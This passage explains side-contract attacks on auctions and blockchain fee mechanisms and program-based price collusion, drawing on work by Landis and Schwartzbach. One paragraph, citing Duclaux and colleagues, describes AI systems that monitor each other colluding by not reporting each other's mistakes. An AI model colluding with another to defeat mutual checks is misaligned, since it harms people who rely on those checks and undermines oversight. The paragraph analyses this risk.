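The threat can also be much milder, and fall on someone who isn't making any commitments. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers an auction with three buyers and two identical items. The two highest bidders each get an item and pay what they bid. Suppose buyers 1, 2 and 3 value an item at 6, 8 and 10, and everyone knows this. Buyers 2 and 3 ordinarily bid just over 6, which is enough to outbid buyer 1.

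Now suppose buyer 3 submits this contract before the others:

```
if both other buyers commit to bidding one cent: bid two cents
otherwise: bid just over 6
```

If the others agree, buyer 3 gets an item for almost nothing. The other two tie, and the auction randomly gives one of them the second item. The expected payoffs, ignoring the tiny bids, are as follows.

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 | Seller |
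|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| With buyer 3's contract | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Buyers 1 and 2 both gain by agreeing, by 11 in total, but the seller loses 12. The combined loss of 1 occurs because buyer 1 sometimes gets an item that buyer 2 values more.

The attack works only if the buyers' values are close enough together. If buyer 1's value were 3, buyer 2 would get 5 in the ordinary auction and only 4 on average from the lottery, so it would refuse. In larger auctions, the first buyer can also offer a few reluctant bidders a free item. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that, with many bidders whose values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works when there are up to about 53% more bidders than items.

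Blockchains use similar auctions to decide whose transactions to process next, and the attack also works in theory against Ethereum's system. The model assumes that bidders know each other's values, which is only roughly true. But the attack doesn't need every bidder to take part, because the contract can treat bidders who don't know about it the same way it treats reluctant bidders.

### Testing whether a mechanism survives side contracts

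A designer can ask whether the equilibrium payoffs would stay the same if the players could add their own contracts, in any order. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game that passes this test *side contract resilient*. They compare two smart contracts for selling goods online and find that only one passes.

In the one that fails, both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer rejects the goods, the smart contract checks them automatically, and the buyer loses the deposit if they were the right goods. Suppose the price is 5, the deposit is 2 and the goods are worth 10 to the buyer. In an honest sale, the buyer gains 5. But the seller can commit first to sending the wrong goods unless the buyer commits to rejecting the right ones. A buyer who agrees keeps the goods but loses the deposit, for a gain of 3, while a buyer who refuses gets a refund and gains nothing.

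The seller receives 5 whether or not the buyer rejects the right goods, so only a seller who likes to harm others at no cost would do this. In the sale that passes the test, disputes go to an arbitrator who sometimes makes mistakes, so a false dispute puts the seller's own payment at risk. Even a spiteful seller then prefers the honest sale.

A computer can run this test quickly for two players who take turns and see each other's moves. With more than two players, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The designer of a large auction may therefore have to check for specific attacks instead of all of them.

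### Cooperation at other people's expense

The buyers in the auction cooperated at the seller's expense. Sellers can do the same to buyers. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and each chooses a whole-number price from 2 to 100. A single customer buys from the cheaper one, or picks at random if the prices are equal. In the only Nash equilibrium, both charge 2 and each earns 1 on average.

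If the sellers' programs can read each other, both sellers can submit the same program, which charges 100 if the two texts match and 2 otherwise. Each seller then earns 50 on average. A seller who submits a different program faces a rival price of 2 and earns at most 1, so the two matching programs are in equilibrium. This is mutual cooperation between the sellers, and it makes the customer pay 100 instead of 2.

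Leaks can have the same effect. Suppose both sellers plan to charge 100, and one considers charging 99. If the other notices with probability α and drops its price to 2, the expected payoff from undercutting is 99(1 − α), which is less than the 50 from charging 100 when α is above about 49%. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) finds that contracts can also create new equilibria in a game where several vendors set prices.

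Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that check each other's work. Suppose each system earns a reward for reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better if neither reports. Staying silent is then the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma, and it harms the people who rely on the checks. The transparency that lets programs cooperate in their experiment would also let such systems collude.

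The players' consent doesn't protect outsiders either. Two sellers would agree to use a joint simulation device if it helped them keep prices high, and their customers would have no say.

An operator can try to prevent collusion by hiding the programs. If each seller can change its price without changing what the other sees, the theorem on undetectable deviations applies, and the only equilibrium without randomising is for both to charge 2. But this result covers a single encounter, and sellers who meet every day can see yesterday's prices and punish a cut. Customers can also report a cut to the other seller, as in Yamashita's model.

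Partial transparency is hard to set safely because an operator who wanted to stay below the threshold would need to know how cautious the programs are and what kind of signal they receive. In the experiment, with a transparency level of 0.52 and a caution of 0.8, signals about behaviour produced full cooperation but signals about code did not.

Controlling who sees what may work better. The operator could let a regulator read the sellers' programs but prevent the sellers from reading each other's. If the sellers also need to cooperate on something useful, such as sharing safety data, the operator could let them read the part of each program that handles the data and hide the part that sets prices. The visible part would have to reveal nothing reliable about the hidden part. If it contained a verified digital fingerprint of the pricing code, for example, each seller could detect any change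 in another's code and punish it.
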